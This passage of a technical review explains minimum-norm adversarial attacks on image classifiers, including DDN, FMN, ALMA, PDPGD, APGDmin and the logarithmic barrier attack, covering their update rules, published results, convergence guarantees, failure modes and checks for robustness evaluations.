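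In a short workshop version of the paper, Rony and colleagues report that the step size was the only setting they found important to change during the run. Shrinking γ over time also gave shorter perturbations, but they left this out because it amounted to tuning for a particular dataset and network. They did not look for the best starting radius.

The two versions differ on the value of γ in one experiment, which affects only one line of the results. The workshop version states that DDN used a larger γ on MNIST with 100 iterations, because perturbations there are long. The full paper states that γ was 0.05 in all cases and lists the fixed settings as an advantage over the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both report the same mean distance for that experiment, 1.4563, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

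Software libraries use different default settings for DDN, which can greatly change the distances it finds. Foolbox, a widely used collection of attacks, uses the paper's values: a starting radius of 1, γ = 0.05 and 100 steps. An earlier release used only 10 steps. With so few, starting from a correctly classified image, the radius cannot fall below 0.66, more than four times the typical distance on CIFAR-10. The attack would still succeed on nearly every image, and its distances would be valid upper bounds on the minimal distance, but they would mostly reflect the starting radius.

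The documentation for SecML-Torch, another library, gives a starting radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. That suits networks that very small perturbations can fool, but on MNIST, a radius growing by 5% per step would take 78 steps just to get from there to 1.4. The example call in the README of Rony's own library, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, uses 300 steps.

### The original experiments

In the full paper, from a 2019 computer-vision conference, Rony and colleagues compared DDN with DeepFool and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, then the strongest l2 attack in the literature. They attacked small convolutional networks on MNIST (99.4% test accuracy) and CIFAR-10 (85.5%), and Inception v3, a much larger network, on ImageNet. Each experiment used 1,000 images. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine constants and up to 10,000 steps for each.

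For these untargeted results, the mean distance includes only successful attacks. The median also includes failed attacks, each assigned the distance from the original image to a uniform grey one. All times are for 1,000 images on one GPU. DeepFool has no time listed because the implementation used ran on a CPU.

| Dataset and attack | Success | Mean l2 | Median l2 | Gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
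| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 14 min |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST, DDN 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| MNIST, DDN 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 30 min |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10, DDN 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 s |
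| CIFAR-10, DDN 1,000 | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 s |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 35 h |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet, DDN 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 10 min |
| ImageNet, DDN 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 99 min |

On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance using 100 gradient evaluations instead of 54,007. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it was faster and found shorter perturbations. DDN made most of its progress in the first 100 iterations. Increasing the number to 1,000 shortened the mean perturbation by another 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet.

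DDN is faster, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because the Carlini–Wagner attack didn't need that many steps. The workshop version includes a Carlini–Wagner run with 1,000 steps per constant, which the full paper leaves out. On MNIST, that run used 7,402 gradients and reached an average perturbation norm of 1.406, still smaller than DDN's best. On CIFAR-10, it used 3,409 gradients and averaged 0.155, while DDN reached a lower average with 100 gradients.

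On ImageNet, DDN had a lower mean perturbation norm than DeepFool, but DeepFool had the lower median, at 0.266 against 0.319 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. The simpler attack therefore found the shorter perturbation on a typical image, and a minority of bad results raised its mean. Rounding may partly explain the difference, because Rony and colleagues mention it only for DDN and it lengthens perturbations this small considerably. The Carlini–Wagner attack did worst of the three, but it used the settings from its original paper, and Rony and colleagues tuned it for each dataset only in the versions limited to 100 iterations.

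The targeted experiments covered every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 randomly chosen classes per image on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly better, averaging 0.280 against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. On MNIST the two were almost equal, at 1.948 and 1.951. On ImageNet, DDN averaged 0.84 and Carlini–Wagner 0.96, but the Carlini–Wagner figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the two attacks were probably not tested on the same images.

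DDN's advantage was largest when the target class was hard to reach and few iterations were allowed. For the hardest target class of each MNIST image, DDN succeeded every time with 100 iterations. The Carlini–Wagner attack, also with 100 iterations, succeeded on 32% of images when it used one fixed constant. When it tried four constants for 25 iterations each, it succeeded on 70%, with perturbations nearly twice as large as DDN's.

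### Training with DDN

An attack that needs only 100 gradients is fast enough to run inside adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly by training on them. At every training step, Rony and colleagues ran DDN on the current images and trained the network on the results. They capped the length of the perturbations at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, shortening any that were longer. Training on points close to the decision boundary is meant to push it away from each image. The standard method, from Madry and colleagues, instead looks for the point with the highest loss within a fixed distance of the image, even if that point lies far beyond the boundary.

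On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet normally for 200 passes through the data and then for 30 more on DDN examples. They tested it by running all three attacks on each image and keeping the shortest perturbation. At an l2 distance of 0.5, their network still classified 67.6% of images correctly, against 56.1% for the published Madry network. On MNIST at a distance of 1.5, the figures were 87.2% and 67.3%. The DDN-trained networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images in both datasets. But the published Madry networks were trained against l∞ perturbations, so testing with l2 attacks favoured the networks trained with DDN.

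Rony and Hafemann entered the method in a 2018 competition on the Tiny ImageNet image dataset, where attackers could not see inside the target networks. Their network trained with DDN came third among the defences, and their untargeted attack came first. The attack ran DDN on substitute networks to find promising directions, searched along each one for the target network's decision boundary, and refined the best result with a method that needs only the network's predictions. Liu and Cao later used their variable γ to cut training time by about 20% with similar robustness.

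The tests of the trained networks also give some idea of how far DDN was from the true minimum. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, the attack's average distance was only 1% above the average of the shortest perturbations that any of the three attacks found for each image. On the Madry network for MNIST, the shortest perturbations averaged 1.69, compared with 1.84 for DDN with 1,000 iterations and 2.08 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. DDN was the best single attack on that network, but on some images another attack found a clearly closer adversarial example.

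## Why the decoupled attack fails to converge, and the attacks that changed its steps

On most networks in its original tests, DDN came within a few percent of the shortest perturbation that any attack found. On others, its perturbations were much longer than the shortest, or it found no misclassified point at all. Each of these failures was caused by a particular step of the algorithm. Later attacks either replaced the faulty step or returned to using a penalty and adjusted its weight during the run.

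### Runs that find no misclassified point

DDN returns nothing if the classifier correctly classifies every point the attack visits. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) ran DDN on the whole MNIST test set against CROWN-IBP, a network trained so that its robustness can be proved. DDN failed on 5.7% of images with 100 steps and on 0.7% with 1,000. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 97%.

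When the attack fails, the direction of the perturbation must be wrong, because the radius grows large enough to reach any point in the box of valid pixel values. It grows by 5% each time the model classifies the image correctly, so it passes 28 after 69 such steps, and no perturbation of a 784-pixel MNIST image can be longer than 28 without leaving the box. Once the radius is far too large for the box, rescaling and clipping push many pixels to pure black or white, and the perturbation becomes very long. If its length is 10, a step of length 1 turns it by at most 6 degrees, so a search that started in a bad direction can hardly correct it.

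In such a run the radius has grown at every step, which is easy to see in a log. More steps help, because the attack then takes hundreds of large steps after the radius has reached its useful limit. Starting from an image that the network already assigns to another class is more reliable, because the attack then has a valid upper bound before it computes any gradients.

### Gradients that vanish or mislead

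DDN follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this gradient becomes tiny when the network is very confident. Dividing the gradient by its norm restores its size but can't correct an error in its direction.

With two classes and a large margin m, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻ᵐ. One part of the gradient describes how to raise the wrong class's logit and is proportional to e⁻ᵐ. The other part describes how to lower the correct class's logit and is proportional to the correct class's probability minus 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 17, so the second part disappears and the attack only tries to raise the wrong class's logit. Once m exceeds about 100, e⁻ᵐ is also too small to represent, so the whole gradient is zero and DDN divides zero by zero.

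Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). They attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network using projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack, with the cross-entropy loss. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack achieved little. They then divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, and the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traces such gradient errors to underflow and rounding and derives a logit scaling factor that keeps the errors small.

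The direct check is to count the zeros in the gradient at the original image. If there are many, rescaling the logits or switching to a loss based on logit differences may help, but not if the network's output really is flat around the image or the network contains steps with no useful gradient. A random start may get the search out of a flat region. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) also suggests averaging the gradient over several randomly perturbed copies of the image, but does not test this.

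### A direction that settles in the wrong place

Even with accurate gradients, DDN can settle on a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Pintor and colleagues tested it on the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against l∞ attacks. With the best of several settings for each image, DDN's median l2 distance was 1.71, while Pintor's own attack reached 1.23, so DDN's median was at least 39% too high. Random starts and targeted runs can reveal this problem, but repeating the same run would not have, because DDN always starts at the original image and takes the same path.

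The loss also causes a smaller error. With more than two classes, the cross-entropy gradient includes terms from every wrong class, so it is generally not perpendicular to the boundary, and the perturbation stops turning when its direction is still slightly off from that of the minimal one.

Suppose that class A trails the correct class by 1 − 5δ₁ and class B by 1.5 − 10δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to two pixels. The boundary with class A is 0.2 away and the boundary with class B is 0.15 away, so the minimal perturbation has size 0.15. DDN turns towards B, but class A still contributes to the gradient, so the direction settles 12 degrees away from the shortest one and the perturbation has size 0.153. This is 2% too large, and running more steps does not remove the error.

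A loss based on the margin function avoids this error but can lead to a larger one. Among the wrong classes, it considers only the one with the highest score, which at the original image is A. The search moves along the first pixel, A's score stays above B's, and the attack ends with a perturbation of length 0.2, a third longer than the 0.15 found by a targeted run aimed at B.

### Schedules that end too early

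The radius needs about ln(ε₀/d)/γ steps to shrink from ε₀ to a distance d, for example about 45 to go from 1 to 0.1 with γ = 0.05. With too few steps, the radius is still falling when the run ends, and the last point visited is the misclassified point closest to the original input. The user can add steps, raise γ or start from a radius closer to d.

A step size that becomes too small before the direction has settled is harder to notice. DDN's step size falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, regardless of how the search is going. In a run of 100 steps, the lengths of the last ten add up to about 0.17. Together, these steps can turn a perturbation of length 1.4, typical for MNIST, by at most 7 degrees. In a run of 1,000 steps, the lengths of the last hundred add up to 1.8, enough to turn it by more than 70 degrees.

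Both runs will look settled at the end because of the schedule, so only a comparison shows whether the shorter one had finished. Rony and colleagues report DDN's results with both budgets in the ALMA paper. On an undefended MNIST network, going from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced the median perturbation norm only from 1.39 to 1.37. The median fell from 2.17 to 1.91 on a network with adversarial training, and from 1.46 to 0.97 on CROWN-IBP, which means the 100-step figure for CROWN-IBP was at least 50% too high.

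### Clipping and the nominal radius

DDN clips pixels after setting the length, so the perturbation can be shorter than the radius. In the two-pixel example at (1, 0), where the black pixel can't get darker, the perturbation reaches its final length of 0.333 early in the run, when the radius is still about 0.44. The gap closes as the steps shrink, because each step starts from the clipped point. With steps of 0.01, the length and radius agree to within 0.1%.

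An evaluation that records the radius as the distance would overstate the distance by a third at that early stage. Measuring the final perturbation avoids this error. Clipping can also waste steps, because the radius may grow well past the perturbation's actual length while many pixels are at their limits, and it then needs as many steps to shrink back.

### What is proved

No theorem shows that DDN reaches a local minimum. The strongest result for a related attack comes from Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*. Their MarginAttack alternates two moves. In l2, the restoration move is a DeepFool step of adjustable size α from the current point x′:

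z = x′ − α m(x′) ∇m(x′) / ‖∇m(x′)‖²

The projection move then brings the point closer to the original image x while leaving the margin roughly unchanged. With v = z − x, and n for the gradient direction at z, it is

x″ = z − β (v − (v·n) n).

The bracket is the part of the perturbation that runs parallel to the boundary, so the move removes exactly what the perpendicularity condition forbids. (The printed formula for the coefficient of n has the wrong sign. The version here follows from the condition that the margin stays constant.)

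Zhang and colleagues prove that the iterates converge to a local minimum x* under nine conditions. Six concern the network near x*:

- The gradient of the margin exists throughout the neighbourhood, except for jumps such as those that ReLU units cause.
- The direction of the restoration move approaches its value at x* as the point approaches x*.
- The size of the gradient stays between two positive limits.
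- The slope along a restoration move doesn't collapse on the way.
- The boundary doesn't curve around the original image more tightly than a sphere through x* would.
- There is no other minimum in the neighbourhood.

Two more conditions govern the step sizes. The restoration step α is constant and below a certain limit, and the projection step β shrinks like 1/kᵛ at iteration k, for some v between 0 and 1. The projection steps get arbitrarily small, but their sum is infinite, so they can't stop the search early as a fixed schedule can. The ninth condition is that the attack has already entered the neighbourhood.

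The earlier curved example, with margin 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂², shows why the condition on curvature matters. At (1, 0), where DeepFool stops, the boundary curves four times as tightly as the circle around the original image. Neither of MarginAttack's moves changes that point, although it is not a minimum. At the true minimum (0.25, 0.61), the boundary curves much less than the circle, so the theorem applies.

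This theorem improves on the result for DeepFool, which only guarantees a point on the boundary. But its guarantee is local, and the ninth condition assumes away the hardest part of the search. The theorem also requires the gradient to exist at x*, so it doesn't cover a minimum where a ReLU network isn't differentiable. The limit on α has the number of pixels in a denominator and depends on constants of the unknown neighbourhood, so nobody can check whether a practical run satisfies it.

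The implementation also addresses several of DDN's other failures. Its restoration move accounts for the box by recomputing the step for the pixels that can still change. At (1, 0) in the two-pixel example, this gives the exact answer, 0.333, in one move. For the first ten moves, the implementation tries several wrong classes and picks the one that gives the shortest perturbation, which would find class B in the example above. The last 20 moves are all restoration moves, so that the run ends on a misclassified point.

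### FMN: estimating the radius

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues is DDN's closest relative. It replaces the starting radius with the affine estimate of the distance to the boundary. Until the attack has found a misclassified point, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q,

where q is the dual norm, as in the affine formula. On an affine classifier the first radius is already the true distance, so the radius has nowhere to travel. Once the attack has found a misclassified point, with δ* as the shortest so far, the rule is

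ε ← (1 + γₖ) ε if the answer is right,

ε ← min((1 − γₖ) ε, ‖δ*‖ₚ) if it is wrong.

The minimum in the second line removes any excess radius left by clipping. The rate γₖ falls along a cosine curve, to 0.0001 in the published experiments, so the swings around the boundary die out. DDN's swings stay at 5%. The perturbation itself changes by

δ ← clip(Π(δ − αₖ ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂)),

where Π is the projection onto the ball of radius ε in the chosen norm, and clip keeps the image within the box. Because FMN uses the margin in place of cross-entropy, confident predictions don't erase its gradient. The projection also works in l∞, in l1 (the sum of absolute changes) and in l0 (the number of changed values), where it keeps only the largest ε entries. DDN always stretches the perturbation to the full radius, which according to Pintor and colleagues hinders the search in sparse norms such as l0 and l1. FMN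 only shortens perturbations that are too long.

That last change can make FMN slow to leave a flat region. DDN's stretching carries it out even if the gradient is poor, but FMN's perturbation grows only through its own gradient steps, so it grows slowly if these point in different directions. This may explain why FMN did worse than DDN on CROWN-IBP in the ALMA paper, with success rates of 68% against 94% at 100 steps and 89% against 99% at 1,000. The affine estimate doesn't help when the gradient is this small either. With a margin of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.01, it gives a radius of 1,000, which is too large to limit the perturbation.

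Pintor and colleagues avoided outright failures by also running FMN from a misclassified image. A ten-step binary search along the line back to the original image finds a point near the boundary, and FMN starts from there. The decaying step sizes guarantee only that the iterates stop moving, although Pintor and colleagues describe them as ensuring convergence. They give experimental evidence, but no proof, that the attack stops near a good local minimum.

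### ALMA: a multiplier that adjusts itself

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, gives up the radius altogether and returns to a penalty, but adjusts the penalty's weight during a single run. At each step it moves the image against the gradient of

D(x + δ, x) + P(d, ρ, μ),

where D is the distance to be minimised, d measures how far the image is from misclassification, and P is a smooth penalty with slope μ at d = 0. The multiplier μ takes over the role of the constant c. After each evaluation, ALMA updates it by

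μ ← a μ + (1 − a) P′(d, ρ, μ),

where P′ is the slope of the penalty at the current d, and a is 0.5 for 100 steps and 0.9 for 1,000. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.13 at d = 0.5 and 0.44 at d = −0.5. The multiplier therefore rises to 1.11 after a correct answer of that size and falls to 0.94 after a wrong one.

At d = 0 the slope equals μ, so the multiplier stops changing exactly on the boundary. If the image has also stopped moving there, the gradients of the distance and the penalty cancel, which is the perpendicularity condition. A smooth penalty with a fixed constant always stops short of the boundary, and updating the multiplier removes that error.

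Several details of ALMA address failures described above. For d, ALMA uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by 10 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the scale of an overconfident network's logits doesn't affect it. The step size stays constant until the attack finds a misclassified point, then decays. If ten steps pass without a misclassified point or a 5% reduction in d, ALMA raises ρ by 20%, which makes the penalty steeper. ALMA also averages the multiplier to prevent it from spiking. On one MNIST image, this averaging shortened the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

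Since ALMA needs only the gradient of D, it also works with measures of visual similarity that have no simple projection. The standard method minimises the objective almost completely before each update of the multiplier. Rony and colleagues found this too slow, so they update the perturbation and the multiplier together, which means the usual convergence theory does not apply.

With 1,000 steps, ALMA found a misclassified point for every image on all the MNIST networks in the paper. But on CROWN-IBP its median distance was 1.26, against 0.97 for DDN, even though DDN's median includes its failures. Rony and colleagues note that raising ρ makes success more likely but also makes the perturbation larger. With only 100 steps, ALMA's median was 4.96, and they advise against using fewer than 100.

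### PDGD and PDPGD: two players

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, also adjust the penalty weight during the run, but they base the adjustment on the classifier's answer alone. They describe the search as a game. One player chooses the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + eᵐ),

where m is the margin at x + δ and the weights sum to 1. The other player chooses the weights. In primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), each iteration updates both:

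δ ← clip(δ − θ ∇[λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + eᵐ)])

λ₂ ← λ₂ eᵗ if the answer is right, λ₂ e⁻ᵗ if it is wrong, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

(The second line follows the paper's description in words because the printed formula rewards the wrong case.) This rule resembles DDN's radius rule but adjusts the penalty weight instead of the radius. To keep the weight from swinging, Matyasko and Chau average it over recent steps and reduce both step sizes, θ and t, during the run. The loss also works where cross-entropy fails, because its slope is greatest when the network is confident and correct.

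PDGD still needs a gradient of the norm. In l∞ that gradient involves only the largest change, and in l0 it is zero almost everywhere. The proximal version, PDPGD, takes the gradient step on the loss alone and then applies an operation that shrinks the norm directly:

δ ← clip(prox(δ − θ ∇log(1 + eᵐ))).

For the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) and a threshold of 0.1, the l2 operation shortens the whole vector by 0.1, to (0.24, 0.32). The l1 operation takes 0.1 off each entry, giving (0.2, 0.3). The l0 operation sets entries below its threshold to zero, so a threshold of 0.35 gives (0, 0.4).

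Matyasko and Chau cite convergence rates for these updates. After T steps, the error falls like 1/T for gradient descent on smooth functions and for the proximal method, but only like 1/√T for ordinary descent on a norm with corners. These rates hold for convex functions, and a network's margin is not convex. They give a reason to expect PDPGD to be faster in l1, but they don't show that either attack finds a minimum. Both attacks rely on random starts and then refine the best result for another 500 iterations.

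### APGDmin: steps that follow the radius

The newest of these attacks is APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026. It adapts APGD, the fixed-budget attack in AutoAttack, to the minimum-norm problem. The radius starts from the affine estimate and then follows FMN's pattern, shrinking towards the shortest perturbation after a success and growing otherwise. The step size η changes with it:

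η ← η · ε_new / ε_old.

A step therefore turns the perturbation by about the same angle whether the radius is 0.15 or 1.4, which is not true of DDN. At certain checkpoints the attack also halves η and returns to the best adversarial example so far:

η ← η/2, δ ← δ*.

Returning to the best point addresses a search's drift away from a good point while its steps are too large to improve on it. But it can't free the search from a poor local minimum, so Scionis and colleagues add random starts and targeted runs from outside. They also run the attack with two losses, cross-entropy and the scaled logit difference on which ALMA's loss is based. They don't prove any convergence results for the attack.

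### Checking a run

All these attacks return an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, so one can do several runs on the same image and keep the shortest valid perturbation. An additional run can't make the estimate worse, but it takes compute and may not improve the estimate enough to justify it.

Scionis and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They used a greedy procedure to divide a budget of network passes among attacks, random restarts and targeted runs, at each step adding the option that brought the most improvement per pass. The selections for l2 were as follows.

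| Total passes per image | First runs of each attack | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| 12,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

With a small budget of passes, it worked best to run different attacks with a few restarts, and targeted runs were added only as the budget grew. In l∞, restarts used 8,700 of the 12,000 passes and targeted runs only 100. The procedure optimised an average over mostly defended networks, so a single network may need a different mix. For a network with many similar classes, targeted runs are the natural way to fix the error in the example with classes A and B.

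The schedules of DDN and FMN depend on the total number of steps, so checking whether a run was long enough requires repeating it with more steps. Stopping a 1,000-step run at step 100 doesn't reproduce a 100-step run, whose steps would already be small by then. The shorter run's result is also worth keeping, because a longer run can do worse. In one ImageNet comparison in the ALMA paper, FMN's l1 success rate fell from 94.3% to 93.9% when it had ten times as many steps.

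Running the attack again with a different loss can reveal problems with the gradient. If cross-entropy and the margin give very different distances on the same images, the gradient of at least one of them is leading the search in poor directions. The perpendicularity check needs the gradient of the margin whichever loss the attack uses, because the cross-entropy gradient may not be perpendicular to the boundary even at an exact minimum.

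Plots of distance against iteration usually show the shortest adversarial perturbation found so far. That curve can never rise, and it flattens whenever the steps become small, even if the attack hasn't converged. It is more informative to record the radius at each step and whether the perturbed input is adversarial. When DDN is working well, the radius reaches some level and then oscillates around it, while the input alternates between adversarial and non-adversarial. The run needs more steps if the radius only falls, and a radius that only rises means the attack hasn't found an adversarial example.

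An attack can level off quickly at a distance larger than the minimum. On CROWN-IBP, Pintor and colleagues measured how many queries each attack needed to get within 10% of its own final l2 distance. FMN needed 190 and DDN 474, but with the best settings for each image, FMN's median distance was 0.94 and DDN's was 0.79.

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate this kind of diagnosis. They define six indicators that a program can compute from an attack's run, link each to a remedy, and use them to correct earlier robustness evaluations among more than 15 models.

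None of these checks helps much if every attack in the comparison depends on the same uninformative gradients. Scionis and colleagues accept this limit for their own collection, which contains only gradient-based attacks. Matyasko and Chau cite earlier advice to also test defences with an attack that uses no gradients. Such an attack has less information, so it should normally do worse. If it finds shorter perturbations, the network's gradients are masked and the distances from the gradient-based attacks are too long.

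## The logarithmic barrier attack

Some runs of DDN never find a misclassified point. *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack* (Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman, 2019) introduced the logarithmic barrier attack, which starts from a misclassified point, just as interior-point methods start from a feasible point, and then shortens the perturbation.

### The barrier

For a misclassified image, the score gap −m(x + δ) is positive. It is the amount by which the highest wrong class beats the correct one. The attack minimises

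‖δ‖² − λ log(−m(x + δ)),

where λ is a positive weight. The first term pulls the image back towards the original, and the second is the barrier at the decision boundary.

The barrier is low but becomes very steep as the score gap shrinks. With λ = 0.1, its height is 0 at a gap of 1, 0.46 at 0.01 and 1.38 at 0.000001. Its slope at these gaps is 0.1, 10 and 100,000.

A gradient step of size h changes the perturbation to

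(1 − 2h) δ − hλ ∇m / |m|.

The first part of each update shortens the perturbation by a fixed percentage. The second part is proportional to ∇m / |m|, where m is the gap between the logits of the wrong and correct classes. It pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, and more strongly as the gap closes. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves ∇m / |m| unchanged, so an attack that works on logits doesn't depend on their scale.

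### The attack step by step

The attack needs a misclassified image to start from. To find one, it adds random noise to the original image and clips the result to the box. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, the attack adds more noise, 1% stronger than in the previous round, for up to 1,000 rounds. For l2, the noise is Gaussian. Without clipping, the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 per pixel value after 300 rounds and 0.5 after 500. For l∞, each round raises about one pixel value in a hundred, chosen at random.

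Finlay and colleagues found that noise gave starting points closer to the original image than photographs of other classes did. But some networks may assign pure noise to the image's correct class, and then no amount of noise produces a misclassified starting point. A photograph of another class would work in that case.

From the start u, the l2 attack runs as follows:

```
λ ← 0.1
repeat 15 times:
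    repeat up to 200 times:
        new ← u − 0.005 · gradient of [‖u − x‖² − λ log(−m(u))]
        new ← clip(new, 0, 1)
        while the answer at new is right:  new ← (new + u) / 2
        moved ← ‖new − u‖;  u ← new
        if moved ≤ 0.000001:  leave the inner loop
    λ ← 0.75 · λ
return u
```

The `while` line is the backtracking step. If a new image is correctly classified, the attack moves it halfway back to the previous image, and repeats this until the image is misclassified again. A run takes at most 3,000 gradient steps. The l∞ version uses a step size of 0.1 and 25 values of λ with up to 1,000 steps each, so it can take up to 25,000 steps.

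The attack uses a barrier only for the misclassification constraint and enforces the box by clipping. This works on the earlier two-pixel example at (1, 0), where the black pixel can't get darker. For the last λ, the barrier objective's minimum within the box is at a distance of 0.336, compared with a true distance of 0.333.

For ImageNet, Finlay and colleagues required the correct class to drop out of the top five. The barrier then becomes a sum of five logarithms, one for each of the five highest scores.

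### The central path

As λ shrinks, the minimiser of the barrier objective moves towards the boundary. The curve it follows is called the central path.

For an affine margin with a unit gradient and a true distance d, a perturbation of length t in the right direction has a score gap of t − d. The attack therefore minimises t² − λ log(t − d). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2t(t − d) = λ, so

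t = (d + √(d² + 2λ)) / 2.

A different gradient norm only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the formula holds for any affine margin. The default settings reduce λ from 0.1 to 0.0018 in fourteen steps before the last round.

| True distance | Minimiser at λ = 0.1 | Minimiser at λ = 0.0018 | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.048 | 1.0009 | 0.09% |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.6% |
| 0.12 | 0.292 | 0.127 | 5.8% |

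The relative excess is roughly λ/(2d²), so a final λ that is accurate for MNIST, where distances are above 1, is too large for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A few more reductions of λ would fix this, and ten more would bring the excess at a distance of 0.12 down to 0.3%.

The central path is also simple in the earlier curved example, where the margin is 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂². The minimisers are (0.25, ±√(0.375 + λ)). As λ decreases, the upper path runs straight down from (0.25, 0.689) to (0.25, 0.614), and the perturbation's length falls from 0.733 to 0.663. The true distance is 0.661.

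DeepFool stopped at (1, 0) in this example. The barrier attack stays there only if the perturbation has no sideways component, which a noisy start makes very unlikely. Any sideways component grows by about 3% per step where the pull and the push balance along the first axis.

### Steep gradients near the boundary

The formula gives the point where the attack would end if it solved each barrier problem exactly, which it often can't do with a fixed step size.

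In the affine example with a true distance of 1, each step near the minimiser multiplies the remaining error by a constant factor. At λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.77, so the error shrinks towards zero. At the last λ it is about −10, so the error changes sign and grows about tenfold with each step. The steps are unstable from the eighth reduction of λ onwards.

Suppose the perturbation has length 1.020 in the last round. The next two steps shorten it to 1.010 and 1.001. The following step crosses the boundary, and backtracking returns the length to 1.0004. The barrier is so steep there that the next step lengthens the perturbation to 1.012. The effect is larger closer to the boundary. From 1.0001, a single step increases the length to 1.079, and the attack then needs about eight steps to get back.

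At a true distance of 0.12, by contrast, the steps are stable but settle on a point 5.8% too far away.

Finlay and colleagues' attack returns the last image of the run, which may be in the middle of one of these swings. *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor, ProxLogBarrier, which instead returns the shortest misclassified perturbation it has visited, as DDN does.

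A step size that shrinks near the boundary would deal with the cause. Hinder and Ye (2018), in *Worst-case iteration bounds for log barrier methods for problems with nonconvex constraints*, show how badly a fixed step size can perform, even when minimising x between 0 and 2. A step small enough to be safe near the boundary is far too small in the middle. For a barrier weight of 0.05, one version of their bound requires more than three million steps. If the step size adapts to the distance from the boundary, the number of steps grows only polynomially as the weight shrinks.

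Backtracking solves half of this problem by letting the attack take large steps without leaving the misclassified region. But it only checks that the input is still misclassified, so it can accept a step that makes the perturbation much longer. Finlay and colleagues mention an alternative they did not implement, the Armijo–Goldstein condition, which also requires the objective to fall by a sufficient amount.

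### Which kind of convergence

Once the attack has a misclassified starting image, it always returns a misclassified image. Backtracking moves toward the previous image, which the network misclassifies, so it eventually reaches a misclassified point and stops.

To reach a local minimum, the attack would also have to solve the barrier problems accurately, and the margin would have to be smooth. Hinder and Ye prove that a barrier method with carefully chosen steps gets close to a Fritz John point, which meets a necessary condition for a local minimum. In this problem, that is the perpendicularity condition where the boundary is smooth and the box is inactive. Their theorem requires first and second derivatives that don't change too abruptly, and a ReLU network fails this at every crease. Their method also uses curvature, while Finlay and colleagues chose plain gradient descent because Newton-type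 solvers required too much computation for networks.

Pooladian and colleagues quote a theorem that the limit points of their kind of iteration are stationary. The theorem assumes that the gradient of the smooth term changes at a bounded rate. The gradient of a logarithmic barrier can change arbitrarily fast, so the theorem doesn't cover their attack, though it motivates it.

Finlay and colleagues write that the solution of the original problem "is recovered" as λ goes to zero, and that a theory called Γ-convergence makes this precise. Their argument is about the global minimiser of each barrier problem, but gradient descent finds at best a local one. The misclassified region is neither convex nor, in general, connected, so an image that starts in one part of it may never reach the part closest to the original.

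In the earlier example with two wrong classes, the result depends on where the run starts. The boundary with class A is 0.2 away along the first pixel, and the boundary with class B is 0.15 away along the second. A run that starts at a perturbation of (0.5, 0.1) is in class A. Only A's score enters the gap, so the run moves along A's boundary and ends near (0.2, 0), which is a third farther away than the correct answer, (0, 0.15). A run that starts at (0.1, 0.5) ends near the correct answer. Finlay and colleagues note that several random starts would improve the attack, but they used only one.

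Where the barrier is steep, it can also push the image across correctly classified territory and into a different misclassified area. Backtracking doesn't undo this step, because the image is still misclassified. Finlay and colleagues rarely saw a push send the image far away and leave it correctly classified.

### Results in l2

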